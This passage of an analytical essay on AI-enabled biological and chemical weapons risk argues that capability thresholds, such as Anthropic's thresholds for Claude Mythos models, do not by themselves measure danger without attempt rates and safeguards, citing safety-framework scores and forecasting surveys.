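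Tests of this kind hold willingness fixed by design. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant an attacker's life story, path to radicalisation and motives to role-play. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it cannot be used to estimate how many real people would begin an attempt.

*CB Threat Models* quotes Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, yet described the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". These judgments are consistent because the threshold concerns what people could do with the model's help, while the risk also depends on safeguards and on how many people try.

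A second Anthropic threshold covers novel weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, it concerns whether a model could replace the extremely specialised experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need, and Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. Such teams mostly belong to states and large organisations, which tend to have territory, leaders or supporters to lose. Crossing this threshold would make worse weapons possible, but for people who are on average more restrained than the loners covered by the other threshold, although Aum Shinrikyo is an obvious exception.

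Companies seldom explain how they infer risk from an AI system's abilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state a tolerable probability and severity of harm, and to justify their thresholds with a risk model.

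For terrorist attacks, such a model would need an attempt rate, which Anthropic has admitted it knows little about. In a system card quoted by Transformer, it wrote that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because governments restrict the relevant information.

There is still a good case for thresholds that measure ability alone. A company can test and limit its model's abilities, but has little influence over how many people want to start an epidemic. Waiting for a reliable attempt rate would also be reckless, because one may never exist. Even with the much lower rate from Righetti's appendix for people without biology doctorates, the AI scenario adds an average of about 4,300 deaths a year, which would justify considerable effort on safeguards.

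Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

A model's risk depends on who can use it and whether they want to cause harm, as well as on its abilities, so a capability threshold is not a measure of danger. Two models that give the same uplift could carry very different risks if one is open to anyone and the other only to vetted laboratories. A model could also become more dangerous without any change in its abilities, for instance if a widely reported attack inspired imitators.

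AI companies have some evidence about attempts in their incomplete records of users who ask for help with weapons. If several companies used the same method to count the users each year who kept working towards a weapon for weeks, forecasters would learn more about the attempt rate from those counts than they can from plots against American presidents.
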